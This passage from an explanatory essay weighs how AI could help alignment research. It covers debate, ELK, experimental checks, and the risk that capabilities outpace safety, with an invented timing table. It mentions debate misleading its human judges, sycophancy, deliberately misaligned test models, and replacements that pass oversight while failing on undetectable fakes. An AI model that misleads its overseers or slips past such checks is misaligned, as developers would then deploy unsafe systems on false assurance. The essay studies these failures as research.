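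Some parts remain hard to judge, though. For example, experts disagree about how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model, so that might be one of the hard parts. Bowkis and colleagues think that dividing the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. People must then combine the answers. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows logically from the parts, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.

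Christiano and colleagues did not think debate and similar methods would solve ELK, even if they overcame every other difficulty, because the predictor could still contain knowledge that people's AI assistants had not managed to explain. This worst-case objection carries less weight if the predictor is only slightly more capable than the assistants.

### Letting experiments expose the errors

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that experiments or mathematics can check. He compares most empirical alignment research to ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He would automate empirical research first, then use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. For example, automated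 researchers could run thousands of experiments on when debate misleads its judges, or on how honesty in one setting carries over to another.

This is a reasonable order of work. It could also help the search for a worst-case solution, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. They would still have to decide whether the theorem captures what they care about.

Experiments expose errors only if a wrong method produces a visibly wrong result. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity. The mistake did no harm in the meantime, but a mistaken belief that a powerful AI is safe could lead developers to deploy it before anyone finds the error.

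Many alignment errors show up safely in experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest more tests of this kind, such as having non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can grade, or asking models to continue research projects whose results were published after the models' training cutoff. These tests would show whether AI help makes reviewers more accurate or only more confident, at least on questions with known answers.

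### How much time the plan needs

Even research that people can check has to be finished in time. Christiano and colleagues feared that existing methods would fail soon after AI passed human level. They also worried that developers might urgently need a replacement soon after models became capable enough for informative experiments.

AI assistance could speed up the search for a replacement, but it could also leave less time to find one. Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI speeds up capabilities research and another in which it speeds up safety research. Capabilities research may gain more, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. Chen and colleagues likewise expect that alignment progress may become slower than capabilities progress, since some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

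In an invented example, people working alone would need 12 months to replace the current methods, 8 for ideas and experiments and 4 for checking. AI does the ideas and experiments ten times as fast, which cuts the total to 4.8 months, but it also makes capabilities advance four times as fast.

| Situation | Months until current methods fail | Months to find and check a replacement |
|---|---|---|
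| People work alone | 12 | 12 |
| AI speeds up both kinds of research | 3 | 4.8 |
| The same, but developers halve the pace of capabilities | 6 | 4.8 |
| The same as the second row, but reviewers skip half the checking | 3 | 2.8 |

Slowing down and checking less both appear to meet the deadline. A company under pressure from competitors may find it easier to check less, and no one would see the harm if the replacement looked sound.

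Carlsmith considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if AI does most of the alignment research, though he worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve. Restraint matters more if, as Christiano expects, scarce human attention limits how much AI can help. In the example, checking takes 4 of the 4.8 months, so even an infinitely fast AI researcher would save less than another month.

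More time helps with checks that are slow, such as repeating experiments, training more reviewers or waiting for a model's predictions to come true, but not with checks that nobody knows how to do. ARC's fear is therefore less serious for failures like sycophancy, where Anthropic's agents found promising methods within days and people could measure the results. For knowledge that no human can verify, developers might use up even an interval that could be several years long without noticing, because a replacement that fails only on undetectable fakes would look ready as soon as it arrived.

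Developers could refuse to build a stronger system until they have a replacement that works on it. Someone would still have to judge whether the replacement works, and experiments with automated researchers have not yet provided a way to do that for hidden facts of this kind.
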